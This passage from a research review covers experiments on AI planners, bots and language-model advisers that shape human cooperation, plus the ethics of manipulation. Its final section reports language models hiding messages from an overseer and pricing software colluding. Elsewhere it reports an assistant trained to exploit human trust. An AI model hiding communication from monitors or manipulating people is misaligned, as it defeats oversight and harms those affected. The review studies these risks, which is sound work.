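They tried many exponents on the virtual players, and 22 gave the highest earnings. With an exponent this high, the rule is almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full. When the pool holds 140 units, w is about 0.0004, and the player who returned nothing is offered about 0.01 units. That offer rises to 4.4 units when the pool holds 180, 15.4 at 190, and 50 at 200. The rule therefore excludes this player while the pool recovers, then offers them enough to take part properly. Rules that shared equally at lower pool sizes did worse in simulation because returning players received too little to contribute much.

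In a second experiment with people, the simple rule and the planner both produced higher earnings than the proportional rule, with no detectable difference between the two. The simple rule also divided the earnings more equally than the planner. For a third experiment, the researchers retrained the virtual players and the planner on 990 games, including games played under the first planner. The new planner produced higher earnings than the simple rule but divided them less equally.

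Players in the third experiment clearly preferred the simple rule to the planner. They rated it as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play under it again. These ratings may partly reflect a difference in what the researchers told them. The researchers explained how the simple rule worked, but told players under the planner only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. This difference would be hard to remove because a neural network's policy is hard to explain in a few sentences, which is itself a good reason to extract a simple rule.

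A fourth experiment tested whether the planner worked only on beginners. Eighty groups played three games in a row, half with the new planner and half with the proportional rule. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each additional round. Players under the proportional rule got a full explanation of the dilemma, including the 29% threshold. Groups with the planner earned more in all three games. Their earnings rose from the first game to the third, while earnings under the proportional rule fell. People evidently cooperated better with the planner as they gained experience of it, at least over about 80 rounds.

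The same approach may extend to larger groups with many overlapping pools. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) trained a planner for networks where some members belong to many more pools than others. Equal shares drove cooperation to almost nothing, and proportional shares kept it at about 50% with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. The planner raised cooperation to nearly 100% with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3. A simple rule extracted from the planner protects poorly connected members from running out of resources, rewards contributions in the middle of the network, and redistributes from the best-connected members. But the players were all artificial and changed strategy by a fixed formula, so the rule still needs to be tested on people.

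### A planner trained to win votes

In an earlier project, *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) let players judge what a good outcome was by training a planner to win their votes. Each round, one player received 10 coins and three others received between 2 and 10 each, depending on the group. Players put as many coins as they liked into a fund, which grew by a factor of 1.6, and the planner divided it among them. Each group played ten rounds under each of two rules and then voted. A rule's share of the votes determined its chance of being used in a final set of paid rounds, so players had a reason to vote honestly.

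The planner competed against three rules that correspond to well-known views about fairness. Suppose the richer player puts in 5 of their 10 coins, and the other three each put in all 4 of theirs. The fund grows from 17 to 27.2 coins.

| Rule | Richer player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Proportional to coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Proportional to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

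The last rule makes up for the unequal start, but it can discourage the richer player, who gets back less than they put in. The trained planner learned a version of this rule that penalised free-riding by returning almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins. It won 66.2% of the votes against equal shares, 60.8% against shares proportional to coins, and 54.5% against shares proportional to the fraction contributed. When the poorer players had only 2 coins each, it had no reliable advantage over the last of these rules.

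The researchers gave this planner no memory, so that they could read its policy from a chart of how much each side contributed. This made the planner easier to explain, but it could not respond to a player's earlier behaviour. The common-pool planner does this when it ends an exclusion.

Koster and colleagues also tested whether the human records were necessary by training a second planner in the same way, but with simulated players that maximised their own earnings. It learned to give most of the fund to the three poorer players, who hold most of the votes. When people played, the richer ones soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, and 57.2% of votes went to the planner trained on human records. When all players started with 10 coins, the two planners did equally well. Human records may also matter less for other objectives. Balaguer and colleagues trained The Good Shepherd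 on simulated learners to raise total welfare in a similar game, and it still did well with people.

Players preferred the trained planner to human referees. The researchers trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund as referees and paid them £2 per vote. New players who experienced both gave the planner 62.4% of their votes. The human referees responded less than the planner to what players contributed, and gave too little to poorer players who had contributed generously.

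*HCMD-zero*'s repeated procedure produced a similar policy in the same game with about a quarter of the data. Balaguer and colleagues report that this policy won 54.3% of the votes against one that gave players shares proportional to the fraction they contributed, a lead just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

### What the three objectives leave out

The network planner's reward came partly from the group's earnings, the common-pool planner's entirely from what the players kept, and the third planner's from votes. None of them was rewarded directly for making people more prosocial, and cooperation rose because it was a way to increase the reward.

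The common-pool planner's reward did not depend on how earnings were split among the four players. The outcomes were still fairly equal, and among the games that lasted to the end, those with higher earnings were more equal. This result depends on the game, in which keeping all four players involved happened to be productive. In simulations in the earlier version of the paper, adding a penalty for inequality made earnings more equal but lowered the total, so the planner without the penalty had not found the most equal outcome available.

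Votes reflect anything players care about, including fairness, without requiring the designer to define it. But people can vote only on what they have experienced, which here was ten rounds. A majority can also vote to take from a minority. In this game, the richer player's threat to stop contributing offered some protection. A minority with nothing to withhold would lack that protection, and Koster and colleagues suggest adding explicit protections to the objective.

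The best choice depends on what the designer can measure and whom the planner might harm. The common-pool planner raised earnings, but players rated it lower than the alternative, so it makes sense to measure both earnings and approval, whichever the planner is trained on.

### How far the results reach

The participants were online volunteers playing for small sums. Those in the common-pool and voting experiments came from the UK and the US. In the network study, people earned an average of $11.79 for about 27 minutes, and only the 74.2% who passed a test on the rules could play. Strangers with a few dollars at stake may accept a planner's decisions more easily than colleagues or neighbours would, and people may try harder to exploit a planner when more money is involved.

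Two features of the studies could also have skewed their comparisons. In the network study, the researchers fitted the virtual players to data from the comparison groups, so those groups must have played before the planner's groups. Chance differences between the volunteers on different dates could therefore have affected the results. In the common-pool study, the researchers left out the roughly 10% of games in which somebody dropped out. If people were more likely to leave when a rule treated them badly, the remaining games would make that rule look better than it was.

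A more basic limit is that the planners were frozen, while people keep learning. Suppose the common pool is full and each player receives 50 units per round. A player who returns just enough to sustain the pool keeps about 14. A player who returns nothing keeps 50, then gets nothing while excluded. If the exclusion lasts two rounds, the cooperative player has earned 43 units over the same three rounds and the defector is ahead. If it lasts three rounds, the cooperative player has earned 57 and the defector is behind. The planner's exclusions often fell within this range, so a patient player who learned the pattern might be able to exploit it. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that these planners are not guaranteed to withstand strategic players. The fourth experiment is reassuring, since earnings rose with experience, but its players had only three games to look for weaknesses. Training a selfish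 agent against the frozen planner would be a much harder test.

The experiments also don't show what happens after the planner is removed. In the network study, the final structure might sustain cooperation for a while, especially if people were conforming to their neighbours. In the common-pool game, a switch to equal shares would bring back the incentive to free-ride. Researchers could test this by letting groups keep playing after switching the planner off, as Baumann and colleagues did with artificial learners.

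## Influencing people as a group member or adviser

Group members and advisers have much less power than the planners in the previous section, who could redraw a network or decide what everybody received. An ordinary member can cooperate or defect, talk to the others, and perhaps introduce them to each other, while an adviser can only try to persuade people with arguments.

Researchers have tested agents as group members and advisers to people, but have rarely used reinforcement learning to train them to influence anyone. Instead, they have mostly written the agent's rules by hand or prompted a language model. These experiments can show which kinds of behaviour affect people, but not whether reinforcement learning would discover the same behaviour, or something more effective or more manipulative.

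### Bots that help people change partners

Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, placed hand-written bots in groups of 16 people. The experiment involved 1,024 people in 64 groups. Cooperating cost 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents, as in the later test of the trained network planner, but this game lasted 30 rounds. After each round, 5% of all pairs were chosen at random, and one person in each pair could break their link or, if they had none, form one.

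In most groups with bots, each person had one bot as an extra neighbour. Some bots only set an example, by cooperating every time or playing tit-for-tat. Others always cooperated and also offered their human neighbour extra, optional chances to make or break links with other people. The table shows how many people cooperated, not counting the bots.

| What the bots offered | First round | Last round |
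|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Changes to links chosen at random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| New links to cooperators | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Breaking links with defectors | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Cooperation declined with the bots that only set an example, much as it did without bots. The payoffs help explain why tit-for-tat had so little effect. The average person started with 5.4 neighbours, including the bot, so cooperating cost about 27 cents a round. The bot repaid only 10 cents of this in the next round. People also had to make the same choice towards all their neighbours, so they could not cooperate with the bot alone.

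Breaking a link is a stronger response to defection. A cooperator who drops a defecting neighbour saves 5 cents a round, while the defector loses the 10 cents that the cooperator used to provide. Unlike someone who pays to fine a defector, the cooperator gains by doing this, so the bots only had to give cooperators the chance to drop defectors.

Random offers stopped the decline in cooperation, but offers of new links to cooperators did not help. Shirado and Christakis found that people were less likely to cooperate when they had more neighbours, and more likely to when more of those neighbours cooperated. A new link to a defector raises a cooperator's costs and brings no benefit in return.

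The trained network planner also linked defectors with cooperators and still succeeded, probably because it removed many of the defectors' other links, whereas these bots only added links.

In eight more groups, people knew which neighbours were bots and which offers came from bots. Bots that offered to break links with defectors still raised cooperation.

Shirado and Christakis also tried a single bot with five links in a group of 16 people. The bot cut its links to neighbours who defected and formed links with cooperators. If a cooperating neighbour had a link to a defector, the bot offered to break it. If all of the neighbour's contacts cooperated, the bot offered to introduce the neighbour to another cooperator. These groups clearly cooperated more than groups without a bot. Eventually the bot was making introductions more than half the time, although introductions had failed when bots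 relied on them from the start. Introductions probably do less harm once cooperators have lost their links to defectors.

The groups whose bots offered to break links with defectors happened to start with the least cooperation of the four in the table, which may exaggerate their rise but not their final level. The trained network planner did much better than a hand-written clustering rule in its own study, so the bot groups' 79.4% cooperation rate doesn't show that training is unnecessary. The two studies differed in length and in how often links could change, so their final rates are hard to compare.

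### When nobody can see who contributed

A bot's example may matter even less when people cannot tell what it did. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, studied 236 people in groups of three, each joined by a fourth player that followed a fixed, hand-written rule. They told some groups that this player was human and others that it was an AI.

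In each of ten rounds, every player had 100 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The total grew by half, and the four players shared it equally, so a player got back 37.5 tokens for every 100 they contributed. Players saw only the group's total. Depending on the group, the bot contributed everything, nothing, or the group's average from the previous round.

People did not contribute less alongside an AI, although Mutzner and colleagues had expected them to. Under both labels, contributions began at around 40 to 50 tokens and fell to around 30 to 40. A statistical test ruled out an average difference of more than 5 tokens. People's contributions depended mainly on what they and the rest of the group had contributed in the previous round. The label also had no detectable effect on how people played a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma afterwards.

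The bot's strategy made no significant difference either, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to lead by example. The main analysis may hide some of the bot's influence because it adjusts for the group's previous contributions, which a generous bot would partly act through. But the unadjusted averages were also similar. In the language-model groups described earlier, one player who always contributed everything had almost stopped the decline. People do not seem to follow as readily, at least when they see only the group total and not who gave what.

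The label may also have had no effect because each group included two other people. Mutzner and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which people cooperated less when they believed that all their partners were machines.

### The machine penalty

This tendency to cooperate less with machines than with people, called the machine penalty, also occurs outside games. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports, for instance, that drivers are more likely to refuse to give way to self-driving cars than to other drivers. Giving machines human-like faces or displays of emotion has done little to reduce the penalty. Hiding that the partner is a machine works better, but it deceives people.

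Wang and colleagues tested whether a language model could close the gap openly. They did no training, and simply prompted GPT-4 to play one of three characters:

- The cooperative agent cared about both players' payoffs and tried to help its partner.
- The selfish agent cared only about its own payoff.
- The fair agent cared about fairness and both players' payoffs, but put its own interests somewhat ahead.

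The participants were 1,152 students in China, with 144 in each of eight treatments. In half the treatments, the researchers told people from the start whether their partners were humans or machines, and the results below come from those four treatments. Everyone played ten one-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, each with a new partner. Before choosing, each player sent two messages.

*Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives the payoffs. Players earned 70 points each if both cooperated and 40 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the cooperator 10. Defecting against a cooperator earned a player only 10 points more than cooperating, worth 0.6 yuan, so the temptation was mild.

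People cooperated about as much with the fair agents as with other people. They cooperated significantly less with the cooperative agents, and the gap was larger with the selfish ones. Based on the published test statistics, a randomly chosen person who played with humans would have a higher cooperation rate than a randomly chosen person who played with cooperative agents about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure is about 73% for selfish agents and close to 50% for fair agents.

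All three kinds of agent declared at least 99% of the time that they would cooperate, so friendly talk did not set the fair agents apart. But in 87.5% of the fair agents' games, the two players agreed to cooperate, a higher rate than in any other treatment, including the one between humans. People broke their agreements with fair agents more often than those with humans, though, which probably offset the advantage.

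The cooperative agents always kept their promises, the fair agents occasionally broke them, and the selfish agents often did. Wang and colleagues caution that the link between breaking promises and an agent's results is only a correlation, so it does not show that an agent should break a promise now and then. The fair prompt may have changed the agents' behaviour in other ways too. They suggest that fair agents resemble people who are willing to cooperate but ready to stop if others don't reciprocate.

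Another possibility is that people learned over the ten rounds that they could safely exploit the cooperative agents. The researchers asked participants how often others in the same treatment had cooperated. Those who had met cooperative agents were sharply divided, with some expecting exploitation and others reciprocity, while those who had met fair agents mostly expected cooperation.

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) found no machine penalty with a partner that nobody had designed to be fair. In this newer experiment, 234 people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with either GPT-5.2 or another person. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round. Again, the researchers did not train the model to influence people.

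Without chat, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds. One conversation before each game raised this to 84%, and talking before every round raised it only to 85%. When people could talk before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, but this gap was no longer statistically detectable in the last three games. The experiment didn't include games in which two people played each other without chat, so it cannot show whether people cooperate less with GPT-5.2 than with another person when they can't talk.

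GPT-5.2 played roughly tit-for-tat whether or not it could talk, and it nearly always began by cooperating. People in the silent games therefore had a selfish reason to cooperate, but still defected about half the time. People who could talk to the model could learn at the start what kind of partner they had. Anwar and Georgalos think one conversation was enough because the model then did what it said it would.

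### Partners that people want to keep

If people can choose their partners, an agent can influence them only while they are willing to deal with it. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, tested what makes people want to keep a partner. They trained their agents with reinforcement learning by having them play with copies of themselves, but did not reward them for changing anyone's behaviour.

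The agents played Coins, a game in which a player loses points when the other player takes a coin of their colour. Two agents were selfish, and two had an intrinsic reward for balancing their own gains with their partner's. One agent of each kind was made clumsy by replacing half of its chosen moves. Across three experiments, 501 people played with the agents and rated how warm and how competent they seemed.

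People saw the prosocial agents as warmer and preferred them. These ratings predicted people's preferences better than their scores with each partner did. In the first two experiments, people also tended to like a partner less if it seemed more competent, and preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the skilful one. That makes sense in Coins, because a skilful selfish partner takes more of the other player's coins.

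In the third experiment, people played one game and then chose whether to play the next one with the same partner or alone. They were more likely to stay with a partner that had seemed warm, but how competent it had seemed made no detectable difference.

McKee and colleagues report whom people preferred, not whether a warm partner made them more cooperative. Participants' comments suggest that a warm partner could make people either more cooperative or less. One person wrote that a partner's niceness "made me feel bad so I tried not to take many points". Another had stolen a partner's coins "because it was easy".

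### Advice for and against cooperation

An adviser doesn't play the game, so people cannot exploit it, but it also cannot reward or punish them. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) tested language-model assistants on 1,283 people. The researchers prompted the assistants rather than training them on people's responses.

People played five rounds in groups that normally had five members. In each round, every player had 10 tokens and decided how many to give towards preventing a flood. If a group of five gave at least 30 in total, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, there was an 80% chance that they all lost everything for that round.

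This dilemma is milder than a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the other four players give 24 tokens between them, a player who gives 6 keeps 4 for certain. A player who gives nothing has only a 20% chance of keeping 10, which is worth 2 on average. Players therefore do better by contributing when their own tokens will bring the group up to the threshold, so an adviser can appeal to self-interest.

In the groups with an assistant, each player made a provisional choice, chatted with the assistant for at least 30 seconds, and then made a final choice. Some assistants argued for giving more, while others argued for giving less and offered excuses. The personalised versions also used a questionnaire about how each person liked to divide money. For example, a personalised assistant that argued for giving more talked about duty to people who liked to share, and about protecting their own earnings to people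 who put themselves first. Other groups saw only a fixed message in favour of contributing.

| Advice | Rounds in which the group reached the target, out of 5 | Average contribution | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.75 | 6.30 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message | 3.76 | 6.35 | $0.70 |
| Cooperative, general | 4.29 | 6.62 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative, personalised | 4.20 | 6.57 | $0.71 |
| Selfish, general | 2.54 | 5.62 | $0.54 |
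| Selfish, personalised | 2.04 | 5.41 | $0.49 |

The personalised cooperative assistant raised contributions most in the first round, but over the whole game it did no better than the general version. Its effect soon faded, even though people sent about as many messages in later rounds as in earlier ones. The selfish assistants' effect was larger and lasted all five rounds, especially with personalised advice. Their advice also harmed the people who received it, because groups that more often missed the target earned less.

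Møller and colleagues conclude that selfish behaviour may be easier to entrench than cooperation. The experiment gives this some support, but the comparison was uneven because the selfish assistants typically asked people to give 2 or 3 fewer tokens, while the cooperative ones asked for only about 1 more.

The groups without advice were also already doing well. They reached the target in 3.75 of 5 rounds, so advice could add at most 1.25 rounds. General cooperative advice added 0.54 rounds, or 43% of the possible gain, while personalised selfish advice removed 1.71, or 46% of the possible loss. By this measure, the two kinds of advice were about equally effective.

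The game's rules may also explain some of the fading. Anything a group gives above the target is wasted, so members of a group that exceeded it have a good reason to give less in the next round. One participant noted that the group had reached 31 in the previous round and reasoned that giving one token less "may still work and leave us at 30". A game in which every extra contribution helps the group would better test whether cooperative advice lasts.

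### Why some agents had so little influence

Reciprocating bots had little effect in groups, whether they played tit-for-tat in the network or matched their group's average in the public goods game. In the network, a bot was only one of a person's roughly five neighbours, and in the public goods game, people could not see the bot's response. GPT-5.2's responses could have more influence because it was the person's only partner, but people still cooperated with it far more once it could explain itself.

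Offering to change links gives a group member more leverage, because it can affect how many people a defector benefits from. The effect depends largely on how the agent uses this power, as seen with the bots that gave defectors new links to cooperators. The successful bots responded to each person's behaviour, and the single bot also changed its approach as the group became more cooperative.

It is less clear how long these effects would last without the agent. The single bot moved to the edge of its network in later rounds, which suggests that people were sustaining cooperation largely by themselves, but Shirado and Christakis did not test this by removing the bot. Møller and colleagues kept their assistants in place for every round, so their experiment does not show what happens after the advice stops.

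Reinforcement learning can produce agents that steer people's choices. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained such an agent on a model of human choices. People repeatedly chose between two squares, and the agent decided in advance which squares would give a reward. The agent was trained to make people prefer one square, although it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each.

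The agent learned to place rewards on the target square when a person was likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that one. The 157 people tested chose the target square 70% of the time. This agent controlled people's rewards, so it had more power than an ordinary group member. Also, preferring one square to another is not prosocial behaviour. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an agent to bring about a fair outcome in a social exchange game, which is closer to encouraging prosocial behaviour. But a fair outcome would not by itself show that people had become more generous, because an agent can even out the earnings through its own moves.

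AI advisers can also learn to influence people. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an AI assistant trained by reinforcement learning predicted how its human teammates' trust would change and used these predictions to make the team's decisions worse. To test whether an agent can learn to encourage cooperation instead, researchers could train one as a group member with simulated players, rewarding it only for how much the others cooperate. They could then compare its effect on new human players with that of Shirado and Christakis's single hand-written bot.

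## Design choices for agents meant to benefit society

Before an agent is released to the public, someone has to decide which behaviour it should encourage and how far it may go to get it, because better training cannot settle either question. They also have to decide what the people it influences may know and what they may refuse.

### Whose idea of prosocial behaviour

An agent's reward reflects someone's view of what is good for the group. The researchers chose total earnings as the goal in the common-pool game, while the players' votes set the goal in the voting game. A designer who sets the goal can protect people whom a majority would outvote. But the designer may misjudge what the group values, and the group then has no way to correct the mistake.

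Giving the group control has its own problems, because players who expect to be fined for defecting have a selfish reason to vote against fines, and the agent may also influence the vote. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that a system trained on people's approval can sometimes gain more by changing people than by serving them. They suggest asking people in advance what they want, such as how much time to spend on a social network next month, and asking later whether they approve of how they have changed. A designer could ask a group how strictly to treat free-riders before the agent can influence the answer.

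The agent could also decide for itself what would benefit society. According to OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but its models should not pursue that goal autonomously. They should instead follow the company's rules and the applicable instructions of developers and users, because OpenAI values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. Under this policy, an office assistant should presumably not try to make its user's colleagues more generous just because it expects the office to benefit. The drawback is that a model that follows instructions will also serve narrow aims. A user might ask it to get a team cooperating at everyone else's expense, and only the limits set by OpenAI and the developer would prevent it from helping.

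Anyone who can later change an agent's goal has as much power as the person who set it. Hsing and colleagues trained one agent to persuade others to cooperate and another to persuade them to defect, and both worked, so an operator who could quietly retrain a trusted agent could turn it against its group. Requiring the group's agreement for every change would prevent this but would delay urgent repairs. One compromise is to let the operator stop the agent at any time but change its goal only with the group's agreement.

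### Which means are acceptable

Advice is the easiest way of influencing people to defend, because the person still makes the choice. It can still do harm, since advisers can also persuade people to be selfish. A rule against lying does not solve this. Carroll and colleagues note that someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real, recent crashes.

With an open payment, the recipient can compare the offer with what they would give up by cooperating. But the payer decides which behaviour to pay for, and a recipient who badly needs the money may feel unable to decline.

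Control over shares also influences people who ignore advice and turn down payments, but it leaves them little room to bargain. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of coercion as leaving the target with only one acceptable option, and a planner that offers a player nothing until they behave better comes close to this. Yet cooperation may be impossible without some coercion. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, observe that punishment often sustains cooperation, and that a legal contract works because each side accepts a penalty for breaking it. Control over shares is likewise easier to defend if the members adopted the rule themselves.

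The case for covert steering is that it works on people who would refuse the alternatives, and on programs whose owners the designer cannot reach. The experiments give little support to another possible reason for secrecy, the fear that an agent will lose its effect once people know about it. Shirado and Christakis's bots still raised cooperation when people knew which neighbours were bots, and people cooperated about as much with Wang and colleagues' fair agents, which were openly artificial, as with other people. People also can't report an agent's mistakes if they don't know about it. A designer who thinks secrecy is necessary should at least test the open version first.

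### What people know, and whether they can refuse

Carroll and colleagues note that a person may not know how an AI system makes decisions, how its designers trained it, or even that it is operating. They find it unclear which of these matter most. People need to know at least that an influencing agent is present and what it is rewarded for, because otherwise they would not know what to object to.

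Disclosing the exact rule is more contentious. Players in the common-pool experiment preferred the rule that the researchers could explain, but an explained rule is easier to exploit. In the earlier worked example, a player who knew that each exclusion lasted two rounds would profit from returning nothing. Hiding the length would only delay the problem, since a persistent player could discover it by trial and error. Lengthening the exclusion to three rounds removes the profit even if everybody knows the rule.

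A right to refuse cannot cover everything either, because if defectors could opt out of fines, only cooperators would remain subject to them. But people can have a right to leave the whole arrangement if they also give up its benefits. For example, someone who rejects a fishery's catch limit can stop fishing there, but cannot keep fishing without a limit.

How well the right to leave protects people depends on their alternatives. Suppose a member of the common pool earns 14 units a round. If they could earn 12 elsewhere, the planner has to treat them reasonably well or they will leave. If they would earn nothing elsewhere, the right gives them little protection, because leaving would mean losing their whole income.

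Agents that give advice or recommend links can let people refuse each suggestion. In the network study, players could refuse every recommendation, and cooperation still rose. But this protects only the person who receives the recommendation. If an agent advises someone to drop a neighbour, the neighbour can't refuse.

### The charge of manipulation

Carroll and colleagues find four elements in existing definitions of manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Put together, they give the following argument against an influencing agent:

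1. The agent earns more reward if people change their behaviour.
2. It acts through a process that takes this into account.
3. The people are unaware of how it is trying to change them.
4. They end up worse off than they would have been without it.
5. Therefore, the agent manipulates them.

The premise about incentive holds for every influencing agent. Carroll and colleagues describe how to use a causal diagram to check for an incentive, which exists if some path leads from the agent's actions, through a person's behaviour, to the agent's reward. One proposed safeguard for recommender systems is to train them as if their output had no effect on the user, much as a naive learner does. Ignoring their influence on others leads two naive learners to defect, but it also protects people from manipulation. The designer of an influencing agent deliberately gives up that protection.

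Carroll and colleagues assess intent by asking whether we can understand a system as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, without making any claim about whether it has a mind. An agent that calculates a look-ahead step clearly meets this test. For an agent that learned by trial and error, a researcher could test this by changing what its influence achieves and seeing whether its behaviour adapts. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that a system's intention can also come from its designer's. By that standard, all these agents intend to influence people, though their designers may not have intended every tactic.

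Carroll and colleagues distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion by its covertness. They call influence persuasion when people know about it and meaningfully assent to it, and coercion when people know about it but do not assent. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, object that some manipulation is open, as when one person makes another feel guilty to get their way. An agent could openly manipulate a defector in this way by repeatedly telling them how much each neighbour had lost.

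The table applies the four premises to three kinds of influence.

| | Open bonus | Link recommendation | Shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intent | Yes, if the payer looks ahead | Probably | Yes |
| Covertness | Low while the terms stay fixed | Partial | High |
| Harm | Only if the bonus falls below the cost | Depends on the comparison | Depends on the shaper's reward |

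Suppose an agent announces a bonus of 2 points for cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating costs the recipient 1 point, so it gains 1 point each time. It also knows the terms and can decline by defecting. This isn't manipulation, because the offer is neither covert nor harmful. It would be manipulation if the agent secretly planned to cut the bonus to half a point once cooperating had become a habit, leaving the recipient to lose half a point each time. A person in that position might see every payment and still not know about the plan. The lever-puller in the Escape Room ended up in a similar position, working for payments that no longer covered its costs.

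In the network game, a planner might recommend that a defector link with cooperators. The defector sees the recommendation and can refuse it, but may not realise that it is meant to make them more cooperative. Whether this harms the defector depends on what their payoff is compared with. In the earlier example, a defector with four cooperating neighbours went from 0.40 to 0.20 a round by starting to cooperate. But without the planner, perhaps only one of the four would have cooperated, and the defector would have earned 0.10, so they gain 0.10 compared with having no planner. Carroll and colleagues warn that the choice of comparison can hide a value judgement.

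A shaper steers a co-player's learning through ordinary moves, none of which would look suspicious alone. If the co-player is a program, it cannot consent, so consent would have to come from its owner, who may notice the program changing without knowing why. Garcia Segura and colleagues' selfish shaper left its co-player far worse off than another naive learner would have, so all four premises hold in that case. Their second shaper, which earned more for mutual cooperation, influenced its co-player just as deliberately and covertly but left it better off.

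Whether the second shaper manipulates its co-player therefore depends on whether manipulation requires harm. If the co-player were a person, the objection would still be serious, because they would have had no chance to resist and would have benefited only because the designer happened to choose a generous reward. The objection is much weaker when the co-player is a program whose owner gains, though the owner might still want to know that somebody else is shaping the program.

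### The reply that all institutions shape behaviour

A defender of these agents can reply that schools, taxes and traffic laws also change behaviour on purpose. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that a program that chooses maths exercises would be useless if it did not influence what students believe. Doing nothing also has consequences. In the common-pool game, the pool ran out in 95% of games under equal shares, which seem like the absence of interference. Incentive and intent are therefore not enough to make influence wrong.

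Comparing these agents to taxes does not address the concern that their influence is covert. A government publishes its tax rates, applies them to everyone in the same position, and usually keeps them long enough for people to study and vote against them. A trained agent can treat each person differently and change its approach after every move, and even its designer may be unable to state the rule it follows. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in consumer law, where courts ask how a reasonable person would respond to an advert. That test fails when a company tailors the advert to one person at one moment.

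The reply also does not address who authorised the influence. The law gives a tax office its powers, but this does not give similar powers to a company that puts an agent into an online group. The comparison with institutions best supports agents that share these features, such as one that applies the published common-pool rule in a group that has voted for it.

### OpenAI's rules on influencing people

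Developers have begun to write rules about how their models may influence people. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, prohibits using them for targeted or large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. OpenAI published a new version on 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found these limits, the strictest in the document, unchanged.

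OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the new version groups the rules under five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

Mowshowitz quotes a passage warning that a model undermines human agency when it privately decides what someone "really" wants and substitutes its own judgement for theirs. The model may point out that a user could later regret sending an angry email, but it should not act as if the user had already reached the conclusion it expects them to reach on reflection. By this standard, an agent may advise people to cooperate, but may not covertly steer them on the grounds that they will be grateful later.

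The Spec's rules fit group settings less well. OpenAI, developers and users can instruct the model, but a person whose share of a common pool depends on the model's actions may be none of these. Under the Spec, the model should consider the circumstances of those affected, which gives this person some protection but no power to instruct the model. The passages on agency are about people, so it is unclear whether a model may influence what another company's agent learns.

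### Cooperation at other people's expense

Agents that cooperate with each other can harm people outside the group. Dafoe and colleagues give examples of firms that coordinate prices and students who share answers in an exam.

Suppose two shops sell the same product, and each can charge either £2 or £3 above cost. Ten customers will buy at the lower price but only eight at the higher one. Customers go to the cheaper shop, or split equally between the two if the prices match. The table shows the profits in pounds, with the shop's own profit first.

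| | Rival adds £3 | Rival adds £2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop adds £3 | 12, 12 | 0, 20 |
| Shop adds £2 | 20, 0 | 10, 10 |

For the shops, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which charging £3 counts as cooperation. If one shop plays tit-for-tat, the other does best by keeping its price high whenever γ exceeds 0.8. High prices raise the shops' total profit by £4, but the eight remaining customers pay £8 more between them and two others go without. Because the customers are not players, an experimenter who measured only the players' behaviour, total return and equality would record a complete success.

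Adaptive pricing software seems to have led to collusion in a real market, too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of German petrol stations, many of which began using such software in 2017. Adoption raised the stations' margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two competitors (from 10 cents per litre to 12.8, for instance) and by 9% across all markets with competition. The study used market data rather than a controlled experiment, so it does not show directly what the software learned, but Hammond and colleagues think it strongly suggests collusion. They also cite simulations in which simple reinforcement learners independently learned to collude. Developers may therefore cause collusion unintentionally, just by training each agent to make a profit.

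Language models can also hide their agreements. In a 2024 experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, one model had to conceal a message in ordinary-looking text so that another could read it without an equally capable overseer noticing. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time, GPT-3.5 18% and Mixtral 8x7B 16%. Nobody had trained the models to do this, and they succeeded more often when they shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. The more capable models did better, and all three are now old, so the figures probably understate what current models could do. Research on detection has continued, and *Colosseum* (2026), for example, is about auditing collusion among AI agents.

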